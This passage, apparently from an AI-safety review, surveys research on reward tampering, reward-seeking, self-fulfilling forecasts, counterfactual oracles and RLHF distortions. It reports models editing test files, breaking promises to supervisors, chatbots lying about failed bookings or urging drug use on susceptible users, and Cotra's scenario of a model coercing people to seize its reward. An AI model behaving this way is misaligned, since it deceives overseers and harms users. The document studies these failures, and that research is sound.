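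They concede that the argument isn't conclusive and depends on the network's design. If the same weights both imitate people and decide whether to imitate them, the deciding may survive longer. The argument also requires a better use for the weights, because backpropagation by itself wouldn't remove a component that always approves and doesn't reduce accuracy.

### The dispute over reward-seeking

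In reinforcement learning, the weight update clearly reinforces an act of tampering that the model has tried and been rewarded for. Researchers disagree about whether it also produces models that pursue reward itself. Such a model would be more worrying because it might look for ways to tamper that training had never rewarded.

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that this outcome is far from automatic. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. In Turner's example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the AI to do this, such as those for recognising rubbish and picking it up. Later the AI learns that pressing the button changes it. Turner sees no reason why it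 should then want to press the button, because no update has strengthened a decision made in order to get the button pressed. An AI that cares about clearing rubbish would also avoid pressing the button, because it would foresee that doing so would turn it into an AI that presses buttons instead.

In the worked example's terms, Turner's AI starts with p close to zero and does nothing to raise it. Theorems that guarantee that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the most reward assume that the agent explores enough, but an agent that tried every possible action in the real world would soon destroy itself. Turner accepts that an AI that hit the button by chance early on would learn to hit it again, and advises keeping the button away from the AI until it understands what the button does. The essay is about policy-gradient methods, not agents that calculate which plan will bring the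 most reward.

Turner also rejects the argument that selecting for high reward must produce a model that wants reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people care about that above all else. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a red object, training selects equally for seeking reward and for seeking red objects.

Cotra is much more pessimistic in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). She imagines a company that uses human feedback to train a powerful model, Alex, on many kinds of tasks, with only obvious safety measures. Alex comes to understand in detail how its training works and what its graders get wrong. In some situations, saying what a grader wrongly believes earns more reward than telling the truth, so an honest model earns less than one that does whatever earns the most reward, which Cotra calls playing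 the training game. If the developers removed every such situation, the two models would only earn the same reward.

Suppose the grader has a flaw on 5% of tasks, and playing the training game earns 1.0 on those tasks instead of 0.6. The extra reward averaged over all tasks is 0.02, so by the formula from the worked example, the push on the logit for playing the game is 0.02p(1 − p). This is a twentieth of the earlier push, but it is never towards honesty. Penalties for the deceptions that developers discover would push the other way, though Cotra expects them to teach the model to avoid getting caught.

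Cotra then argues that a model with this strategy would eventually take control of its own reward, by editing the number in a data centre or coercing the people who enter it. No training episode would have rewarded such a takeover, so the formula doesn't directly reinforce it. Cotra's argument depends on the model extending a general strategy to a new opportunity, but not on it wanting reward for its own sake, because a model with other goals might seize control to pursue them freely.

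The two accounts differ most on what a model understands when training rewards it. Turner's AI learns to deal with rubbish long before it knows about the button. Cotra's Alex understands its graders long before training ends, so its rewarded outputs may already come from reasoning about the graders, in which case the update will strengthen that reasoning. Language models are closer to Alex in this respect, since they've read about reward and training before reinforcement learning begins.

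Turner accepted this in a 2025 reply, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, and now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022. But he maintains that most observed cheating, such as writing code to fit the tests, is gaming the task and not an attempt to control the reward signal. One commenter doubted that this distinction was natural, and another suggested asking where in the chain from action to reward the model intervenes. That question is useful because a model that edits a test file has altered its reward whether or not it intended to.

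### Motives that earn the same reward

Mallen and Shlegeris recast the dispute as a question of which motives cause themselves to persist. They describe three kinds of model that could all earn the maximum reward in training. The first seeks reward or something closely tied to it. The second has some long-term goal and behaves well so that the developers will deploy it. The third has a patchwork of narrower motives, such as passing tests when there are tests and pleasing the reward model otherwise. Because the three can produce identical outputs, the weight update can't distinguish between them.

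The motives a model ends up with then depend partly on influences other than reward. Mallen and Shlegeris mention habits from pretraining and a possible bias in training towards motives that need fewer weights to represent. When tasks are varied, a general motive has an advantage over a collection of narrow ones, because it works in new environments where none of the narrow ones apply. If developers use only a handful of reward functions, one narrow motive for each may be enough. Testing between training runs also affects which motives are favoured, since developers can offer a model high reward for bad behaviour and see whether it accepts. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the account leaves out how a model might change its motives by reflecting on them.

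### Measuring sensitivity to the grader

An experimenter can distinguish a reward-seeking model from a well-behaved one that produces the same outputs by changing what the models believe the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using models from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One set of documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and a company leadership that preferred the opposite. The other set swapped these preferences.

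The conflict between the two authorities matters. In earlier trials, which described only one authority's preference, models often inferred that everyone else shared it. With a conflict in place, Højmark and colleagues could measure how far a model's behaviour followed the grader:

gap = logit(rate when the grader favours the behaviour) − logit(rate when the grader opposes it)

Here logit(x) is ln(x / (1 − x)), which keeps differences near 0% and 100% visible. Across 14 coding evaluations and four stages of the o3 run, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during training. Gaps between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to authority generally.

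The result was more striking in a test of honesty, where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that wanted honesty. It broke the promise 9% of the time if they had described a grader that rewarded honesty and a leadership that wanted the task finished. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. On the logit scale, the gap between the two conditions was about 0.7 for the early version and about 4.2 for the late one.

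For the late model, the 9% is more informative than the 87%. The model's rate was already close to 87% before it saw any documents, so a simple drive to finish tasks could account for the higher figure. That drive can't explain why the model kept its promise and left the task undone when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. Both versions of the documents lowered the early model's rate, so they may have made honesty more prominent in general, but this doesn't explain the much larger difference between the late model's two rates.

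These results fit Cotra's picture of training better than Turner's original one, but they don't show that o3 was a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because no test made it choose between a higher reward number and a completed task. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if it acts on its beliefs about the grader, whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. They also cite Anthropic's finding that when researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Reasoning about the grader was therefore helping the model earn reward, so a policy gradient would strengthen that reasoning.

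The study also includes two models whose training rewarded tampering directly. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained them on coding tasks where they could edit the test files, and both learned to do so. On short Python tasks, Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model's choice between two ways of building a list followed the grader's supposed preference. The average difference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned test files, so a habit of editing tests can't explain the change. Rewarding one kind of tampering had apparently made the models more responsive to the grader in general.

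The evidence for growth during ordinary training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The method also depends on the model recalling the invented documents while it works, which it did less reliably in complex environments. A small gap on a long task could therefore mean either that the model isn't seeking reward or that it didn't recall the documents.

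## Labels produced after the output has been read

When a language model trains on existing text, its guess can't affect the correct next word, because somebody wrote that word before training began. But if a model forecasts next week's share prices, people may read the forecast and trade on it before the price used to grade it exists. Such a model can change its own label without access to the grader's memory, files or code, as long as somebody acts on its output.

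Every program involved may work as its developers intended. Changing the label this way can still count as tampering under Everitt and colleagues' definition if the developers assumed that the forecast would not affect the event.

### Answers fixed before the guess

*Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* distinguishes postdiction from prediction in the strict sense, which concerns something that hasn't happened yet. In Byrnes's example of prediction, a passenger boards a train at 8:00 and predicts that it will arrive before its scheduled time of 9:00. When it arrives at 9:15, the passenger thinks back to what they knew at 8:00 to work out what they should have predicted. More than an hour passes between the guess and the answer, and anything the guess causes in that time could affect the answer. Postdiction has no such interval, so the guess can't affect the answer.

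A model trained by postdiction can make real forecasts after training. For example, it can continue an article about tomorrow's election, and readers may act on what it writes. But no training update rewards the model for influencing them unless developers later collect data on what happened and train on that too.

Byrnes also describes how postdiction can turn into prediction by accident. In his example, investors feed a stock ticker to a learning system and secretly watch its guesses about the next prices. When it repeatedly predicts a rise that doesn't happen, they decide that the stock is undervalued and buy it, which pushes the price up. When it repeatedly predicts a fall, they do nothing, because they don't like betting against stocks. Predicted rises therefore come true more often than predicted falls, and training gradually removes the predictions of a fall. The system ends up with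 a false picture of the market, in which prices rise for reasons unrelated to its guesses.

Byrnes offers three ways to avoid this drift. People can avoid looking at the guesses until training has finished, or look at them without acting in ways that affect the system's future data. They can also tell the system what they saw, so that it can learn that the investors' purchases caused the rise. This last method corrects the system's understanding of the market, but the system still influences prices.

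### A forecast that changes its own odds

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p that petrol stations will run out of fuel. The more likely a shortage sounds, the more drivers fill their tanks, so the real probability of a shortage is q = 0.2 + 0.7p. The forecaster's loss is −ln p if the shortage happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, which gives an expected loss of

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

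Ordinary gradient descent waits for the outcome and then treats it as a constant, as it does any label. Averaged over the two outcomes, the slope it follows is

(p − q) / (p(1 − p))

This raises p when p is below q and lowers it when p is above q. It is zero only at p = 2/3, where the forecast equals the probability that results from announcing it. Retraining from scratch on each round's outcomes converges to the same forecast. A forecast of 0.2 produces shortages 34% of the time, so the next forecast is 0.34, which produces them 43.8% of the time. Each round closes 30% of the remaining distance to 2/3. At p = 2/3, the forecast is accurate and the expected loss is about 0.64.

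The full slope of L has a second term, because changing p also changes q:

dL/dp = (p − q) / (p(1 − p)) + 0.7 ln((1 − p) / p)

At p = 2/3 the first term is zero but the second is about −0.49, so a higher forecast would lower the expected loss. A higher forecast makes shortages more common, and because the forecast already rates a shortage as more likely than not, the loss is smaller when one occurs. A procedure that tries many forecasts and keeps those with the lowest realised loss therefore moves to about 0.96, where the expected loss is about 0.45.

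| Method | What it differentiates or compares | Forecast | Real probability | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on observed outcomes | The loss on a given outcome, with the outcome held fixed | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Selection on realised loss | The losses that different forecasts earned, including the effects of each forecast | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.45 |

The second forecaster scores better but is less honest, because it announces 96% when the real figure is 87%. It has also made shortages much more common. If the developers used squared error instead of log loss, selection would push the forecast to 100%, although shortages would then happen only 90% of the time.

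Selection doesn't always get this far. The expected loss has another, shallower local minimum at p = 0.15, and a method that improves the forecast in small steps would get stuck there if it started below about 0.36.

In *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson sort training methods by whether they favour forecasts that influence the outcome. They call a forecast a fixed point if it is still accurate after it has been announced. Gradient descent on the score of an observed outcome can converge only to fixed points. A policy gradient instead weights each update by the score the forecast received, so it favours forecasts that brought about outcomes that are easy to predict. Training a model to estimate the score of each possible forecast, then announcing the forecast with the highest estimate, has the same effect. A developer who rewards a language model for accurate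 written forecasts once the events have resolved is using a policy gradient, so the protection that gradient descent gives in ordinary text prediction no longer applies.

### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a company whose machine learns to minimise its prediction errors on any question. An intern worries that the machine's answers will shape events. If it predicts that stocks will rise, they will rise. If several answers would each come true once announced, the machine in effect chooses which one does. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* highlights a second worry, that the machine might push the world towards whatever is easiest to predict, however bleak.

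The other characters disagree about how training would produce this behaviour, and the story leaves the question open. A mathematician points out that each update only moves the answers closer to past observations, so the machine might cycle through the same answers without ever reaching a self-fulfilling forecast. An economist compares the strategies competing inside the machine to traders in a prediction market, who can profit by causing events that nobody else expected.

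Byrnes had raised a related worry earlier the same year in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*. Suppose a system has to complete the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is", and its developers then train it on journal articles about whichever material it names. If articles about pyrite tend to be confusing and articles about hematite are clear, a system that considers how the whole text will continue might answer "hematite" because the articles that follow would be easier to predict. Byrnes also imagined a system inserting a plea for help that asks the reader to input zeros. The plea would be a poor prediction, but if a reader complied, the long run of zeros after it would be very easy to predict.

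A commenter called interstice made two objections. The first was that the solar cell reasoning is inconsistent. If the answer "pyrite" leads to a confusing article, the system should expect a confusing article, not lower its probability for "pyrite". Byrnes agreed that this was the logical conclusion but thought a system relying on rules of thumb might still get it wrong, since people make the same mistake.

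The second objection was that gradient descent does not compare possible futures. If the system predicts that the EU will pass potato laws and the EU passes corn laws, the update makes "corn" more likely. The plea for help would be a less accurate prediction at the point where the system wrote it, so training would discourage it there, whatever happened afterwards. The system would approach a forecast consistent with its own effects, but this would be the first such forecast that training happened to reach rather than the one with the lowest loss. In the petrol example, it would settle at 2/3 without searching for 0.96.

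Byrnes replied that the behaviour could arise without any reward, as a by-product of searching for patterns, including patterns in the system's own thinking. Hubinger found the same gap in Byrnes's later argument about hardware faults. The reply in the comments is right about what gradient descent reinforces, and interstice added that recent systems didn't seem to make such manipulative predictions.

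A self-consistent forecast isn't necessarily harmless, however. In an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a newspaper's AI announces the probability of a run on a bank, and readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money. The real probability of a run after a forecast of p is

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

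This gives three self-consistent forecasts: 10%, 60% and 90%. The 60% forecast is unstable under gradient descent. A forecaster that starts slightly below it drifts to 10%, and one that starts slightly above it drifts to 90%. Whether the bank is likely to survive therefore depends on where training started. Both end points are perfectly accurate and have the same expected log loss, about 0.33, so the loss does not distinguish the worse outcome from the better one.

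### Performative prediction

Economists and sociologists discussed such forecasts long before machine learning. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because people's reactions can make them false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that a forecast can influence an outcome and still be right, but they didn't say how to find such a forecast.

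Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the question into machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For instance, a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Their framework adds one element to the usual theory, a function D that gives the distribution of data D(θ) that results when people use a model with weights θ. It then separates two goals:

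- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that this model produces. Retraining a stable model on its own data changes nothing.
- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model faces the data that it would itself produce.

In the petrol example, the forecast of 2/3 is stable and the forecast of 0.96 is optimal. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss function curves upwards strongly enough and small changes to the model have small enough effects on the data. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1, because each forecast produces the outcome that the other predicts.

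Sudden jumps of this kind occur in practice when people act on a threshold. Schools often give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites data from Wisconsin in which the graduation rate jumps at the cutoff. Pupils below it were much more likely to graduate than pupils above it, because the low predictions led schools to give them extra help, which made the predictions wrong.

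When no single model is stable, Farina and Perdomo use a mixture of models instead. Their result applies to any "no-regret" method, meaning one whose average loss over time comes to match that of the best single model in hindsight. If developers save every version such a method produces and pick one at random for each prediction, the mixture is approximately stable however people react. In the alternating example, a mixture of forecasts just above and just below 1/2 would produce ones and zeros about equally often, and no fixed forecast would do better on those outcomes. Gradient descent is a no-regret method when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped). The losses of large neural networks aren't convex in their weights, so the theorem doesn't directly cover language models.

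A forecast can also be stable without being useful. Perdomo proves that a learner can always find forecasts that match the resulting outcomes on average, provided that the forecasts affect only the outcomes and not the information they are based on. But these forecasts can be the worst available. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening when the forecast is 50% and is certain to happen when the forecast is 100%. The 50% forecast is perfectly calibrated but uninformative, while the 100% forecast would be exactly right.

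Perdomo sees this as a reason to steer outcomes on purpose, which makes sense when people choose the goal, as when a hospital predicts disease in order to prevent it. The mathematics of performative optimality is the same when a forecaster steers events to improve its own score. Someone worried about tampering would draw the opposite conclusion from Perdomo, because this is the behavior the developers wanted to rule out.

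In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) find a further difficulty, a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning about it from samples. In their worst case, an app's existing users behave as it predicts while the wider population does the opposite. The developers would see excellent accuracy in their own data and no sign that the model was wrong about everyone else.

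### Changing the scoring rule

One possible remedy is a better scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. Log loss and squared error are both proper, but only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that a 1956 paper on scoring rules stated this assumption explicitly.

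Oesterheld and colleagues studied forecasts that can affect the outcomes they predict. For every strictly proper scoring rule, they found situations in which the forecast with the best expected score is inaccurate, even though exactly one accurate forecast exists. Under fairly mild conditions on how the world reacts to the forecast, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, except possibly when it expresses complete certainty. In simulations with squared error, inaccuracies of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. The possible error shrinks as the forecast's influence weakens, so the problem is small for a forecaster few people listen to.

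For questions with two possible answers, developers who know a limit on the forecast's influence on the outcome can design a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as they like. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is impossible with three or more answers. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives another solution for two answers, combining a simple class of scoring rules with audits. Neither approach carries over easily to a model that writes its forecasts in ordinary language, since it can choose among countless answers and phrasings.

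### Incentives hidden by the training method

Gradient descent on observed outcomes avoids much of this trouble, but developers can lose that protection without changing the loss. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied this in small experiments. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's data that the learner itself causes. The paper calls an incentive to cause such a shift hidden if acting on it would improve the learner's score but the training method doesn't lead the learner to do so.

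Researchers built two tests. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best forecast for each is 0. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no randomness at the next step. Such a forecast adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces the error later. In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next round. The developers train the agent only on the current round's reward, so they want it to defect.

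Learners trained with ordinary gradient methods passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth and randomly varies settings such as the step size. Each learner still trained on the same short-sighted loss or reward, but large populations often failed the tests. Selection between learners kept those that had made their own future easier, just as selection moves the forecast to 0.96 in the petrol example.

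Failure sometimes occurred without selection. An agent that estimated the value of each move from the current reward alone cooperated 80–90% of the time in three out of five runs. Because it mostly repeated its previous move, it tended to be cooperating again when it received the higher reward from its previous cooperation, and it credited that reward to the current move. A developer therefore can't rely on a short-sighted reward alone to make an agent short-sighted.

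A third experiment simulated a news recommender. Showing users a topic increased their interest in it, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Krueger and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times with and without population-based training, which used 20 learners and a round of selection every ten steps. Selection made the recommender accurate sooner and changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of user, who was presumably easy to predict.

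A more accurate recommender might shift its audience more even if nothing rewarded the shift, so comparing learners at equal accuracy is more informative. Learners under selection caused more change than the others at accuracies above 60%, but less at lower accuracies. This supports the claim that selection rewarded the shift itself, though only in a simulation with a one-layer network and users programmed to drift. A company that tries several recommenders on its real users and keeps the one that best predicts their clicks would be applying a similar selection.

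To remedy this, Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's investment in the future benefits another. It reduced the failures in the two tests to nearly the ordinary level, except in small populations with very frequent selection, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work well in the news simulation.

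### The counterfactual oracle

A more thorough solution is to score only forecasts that nobody has read. In Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, an oracle is an AI that can act only by answering questions. Their "counterfactual oracle" works like this:

1. People ask a question that an automatic system will be able to check later, such as a company's share price in three months.
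2. The oracle produces an answer, and a random process decides whether to hide it. Hiding an answer is called an erasure and happens rarely.
3. If there is no erasure, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. The automatic system waits for the outcome, scores the answer against it and gives the oracle that score as its reward.

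The reward is R = I · S(F, o), where o is the answer, F is the true outcome, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. An answer that people read earns zero whatever it makes them do, so the oracle does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer. This holds even under a policy gradient or selection on realised rewards, because the oracle can't improve its score by influencing people.

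Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, each company made a fixed profit. If people read it, the profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. A company with a fixed profit of 6 therefore made 7.8 when the oracle published a forecast of 6. The error on unread forecasts fell to zero during training, but the error on published ones didn't. Under these rules, a perfectly trained oracle's published forecast is always too low by 30% of the fixed profit. A forecast of 10.5 for the same company would have come true, but training doesn't reward the oracle for giving it.

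Whether this error matters depends on the question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want warnings that stop being true once people act on them. The counterfactual oracle suits them because it describes the danger as it would be without the warning. It is much less suitable for a central bank that wants to know what inflation will be after it publishes its forecast. One commenter on Byrnes's 2019 essay made a similar point with the prediction "You aren't going to think about ice cream", and suggested that the most useful predictions remain true after people hear them.

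The guarantee also depends on the hidden answers staying hidden. Byrnes thinks postdiction may be safer because a counterfactual oracle might influence the world through a side channel. For example, an engineer might read the answer in a log file. Suppose that a petrol shortage has a probability of 0.2 when nobody hears a forecast, and that one in a hundred supposedly hidden forecasts leaks. The probability after an erasure is then 0.2 + 0.007p, where p is the forecast, and the self-consistent forecast rises only from 0.2 to about 0.201. Accidental leaks at this rate hardly matter. But if the model ever produced an answer that was more likely to leak, and that answer earned a higher score, a policy gradient could reinforce such answers.

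People can also break the guarantee if they respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle's scored outcome may then depend on the second one's published answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid repeating the question. They also require that the automatic scoring system can't be manipulated, a condition that the graders of coding agents have often failed to meet.

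The most obvious drawback is that people sometimes don't get an answer they wanted. If the system erases 1% of answers, 1,000 scored examples require about 100,000 questions. A higher rate would speed up training but leave more questions unanswered, and if an erased answer warned of a disaster, nobody would act on it. Some questions are also difficult to score. To grade a prediction about whether a medical treatment works, doctors would have to try the treatment after an erasure, without anyone having read the oracle's prediction.

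*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids discarding answers by moving the erasures into the oracle's planning model. The oracle chooses the answer that would score best in an imagined world where nobody reads it, though people in the real world read every answer. The quality of the answers depends on how well the planning model represents that imagined world. Real outcomes are a poor check on this because in the real world people have read the answer.

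## Human ratings that the model's own outputs shape

A counterfactual oracle earns reward only for answers that nobody reads. This safeguard can't work when the reward is a person's opinion of an answer, because the person has to read the answer first. Yet the standard way to align a chatbot, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), depends on such opinions.

### From comparisons to a reward

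Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. People, or a language model standing in for them, compare the answers. Developers record one as chosen and another as rejected.
3. Developers fit a reward model to these pairs, so that it gives chosen answers higher scores than rejected ones.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

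The third step usually assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often one answer beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

An answer should beat its rival 73% of the time if it scores one point higher, and 88% of the time if it scores two points higher. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until it gives the recorded choices the highest possible probability.

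One common shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs. Another, best-of-N sampling, leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged, has it write N answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

Raters only compare answers that the model wrote, so the model's outputs determine which comparisons exist. The outputs can also affect how raters judge, by pleasing or misleading them.

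### Comparisons that record a winner but no reason

A comparison records which answer the rater preferred, but not why. Hahm and colleagues studied what happens when good answers share an irrelevant trait. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to respond in one of two ways when a prompt contained "can you". About half the time it wrote a helpful answer that kept mentioning "AI", and otherwise it wrote a bad answer without the word. The bad answers were modelled on examples of harmful advice given without any warning.

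GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best answer with the worst. Only the better answer mentioned "AI" in 41.21% of pairs, while only the worse one did in 0.12%. Twenty people who judged answers to 1,000 prompts produced a similar imbalance, 36.05% to 1.31%. Yet when two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time.

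A reward model that could detect only the keyword would fit these pairs best by adding ln(41.21 / 0.12), or about 5.8 points, to answers that contain it. The real reward model could also detect quality, so it based most of the score difference on quality and the rest on the keyword. On new pairs with similar content, it scored the answer with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time, and the average gap was 0.61 points.

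Training on this signal raised the share of answers that mentioned "AI" from 19.4% to 100%, with both a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and DPO. Best-of-16 sampling raised it from 20% to 60%. The answers also got better, so developers who tracked only quality would have considered the training a success. The researchers repeated the best-of-N experiment with nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Tesla and a drive for self-preservation, and all nine increased.

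In the first of two further experiments that help to separate the causes, Hahm and colleagues replaced their reward model with four independent ones that preferred answers without "AI" when the content was similar. Best-of-N sampling still amplified the bias towards "AI", because it favours any trait that accompanies quality, and the better answers happened to contain the word. The model had no influence on those reward models, so this isn't tampering in any useful sense.

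In the second, they trained two ordinary models, in which the keyword had no link to quality, with reward models fitted to the skewed comparisons. The share of answers with "AI" rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other, measured when answer quality peaked. This is the best evidence that skewed comparisons can pass on a bias by themselves. The effect is much smaller than the rise to 100% in the main result, which also depended on the original model's tendency to put the keyword in its good answers.

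Even a weak link between trait and quality can lead to amplification. Best-of-16 sampling raised the share of biased answers from 11.0% to 33.2% when they were only slightly better than unbiased ones, but didn't raise it when the two were about equally good. A small share of skewed comparisons can also be enough, since amplification appeared once 5% of the pairs in an otherwise ordinary dataset had a biased winner and an unbiased loser.

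Existing defences reduced the bias only by giving up much of the improvement in quality. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features held the bias to 59% and 67%, but the models trained with them beat the original only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third, the bias reached 100% and the trained model won more than 90% of comparisons. Collecting fresh comparisons from the trained model and refitting the reward model also helped eventually, because once nearly every answer mentioned "AI", the word no longer distinguished winners from losers. By the fifth round the bias grew much more slowly, but quality also improved much more slowly.

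Hahm and colleagues also tried to detect the problem by checking whether a model's answers to the same prompt form two clusters with different rewards. The check flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the biased model and two for an ordinary one, but they consider its 56% false positive rate too high for practical use.

The researchers deliberately built the link between trait and quality, and they leave open whether it arises in normal training. No update rewarded the model for skewing the comparisons. The experiments therefore show that a model's outputs can distort the reward it is later trained on, but they do not show that training would teach a model to distort it.

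### Pleasing or misleading the rater

An answer that sways its own rater raises its own reward, so the weight update reinforces it directly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Companies have reasons to train on real users' ratings, which are free and plentiful and track customer satisfaction.

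The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot with safety training. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the top sixteenth of conversations counted as a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs-down. The chatbot then trained on both sets with KTO, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. The rounds continued until ratings stopped rising.

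| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge | Encourage it, for example by telling a chef in recovery to take a small hit of heroin |
| Booking | No mention that the booking tool had failed | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | A risky choice that the user enjoyed at first | Play down the risk, for example of skipping a transplant drug |
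| Politics | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

The original chatbot almost always behaved acceptably, except in some cases in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour emerged in all four settings within a few rounds. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion weights, showed the same pattern.

Not all real users would reward harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues also mixed susceptible users with others in the therapy setting. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while treating everyone else properly. In one example, a restaurant owner asks for help after losing his temper with his staff and his wife. The chatbot helps him look for the causes of his anger if its notes describe him as independent, but tells him to yell more if they describe him as gullible. In a post with the same title as the paper, the team add that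 the share of susceptible users barely affected how much harm those users received.

Harmful encouragement can raise a chatbot's ratings even if only a small minority of users rate it highly. Suppose that it raises a susceptible user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 4. A chatbot that can't tell which users are susceptible raises its average rating by encouraging everyone only if more than 57% of them are susceptible. If it can tell, it can encourage only the susceptible users and gain 3 points from each, however rare they are.

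The cue doesn't need to be related to gullibility. The chatbot also learned to target users whose notes suggested that they liked red rather than blue. It targeted users less accurately when their first messages differed only subtly or not at all, and it had to rely on their later replies. In that case, with an even mix of users, 75% of its conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with 20% of its conversations with the others.

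Standard tests missed the targeted harm. On one test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, the chatbot scored 0.14 before training and 0.13 after training in which 2% of users were susceptible. Mixing in standard safety data barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training data. But it lowered the sycophancy score to 0.06, so the harmful chatbot looked safer than the original on this test.

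Filtering the training data worked better, but the results were mixed. GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot trained on them. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter missed this even though the researchers had instructed it to treat hiding errors from the user as deception.

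The therapy setting failed for a different reason. The team's post reports that the filter eventually rejected almost 100% of conversations there, but the chatbot became extremely harmful anyway. The team thinks it learned from the remaining borderline cases that slightly more indulgent replies earn higher ratings, and extrapolated to more extreme ones. Removing every clearly harmful example may therefore not be enough if the ratings of acceptable ones still favor slightly more harmful behavior. The same filter would have blocked most of the harmful therapy conversations if developers had applied it to the finished chatbot's output.

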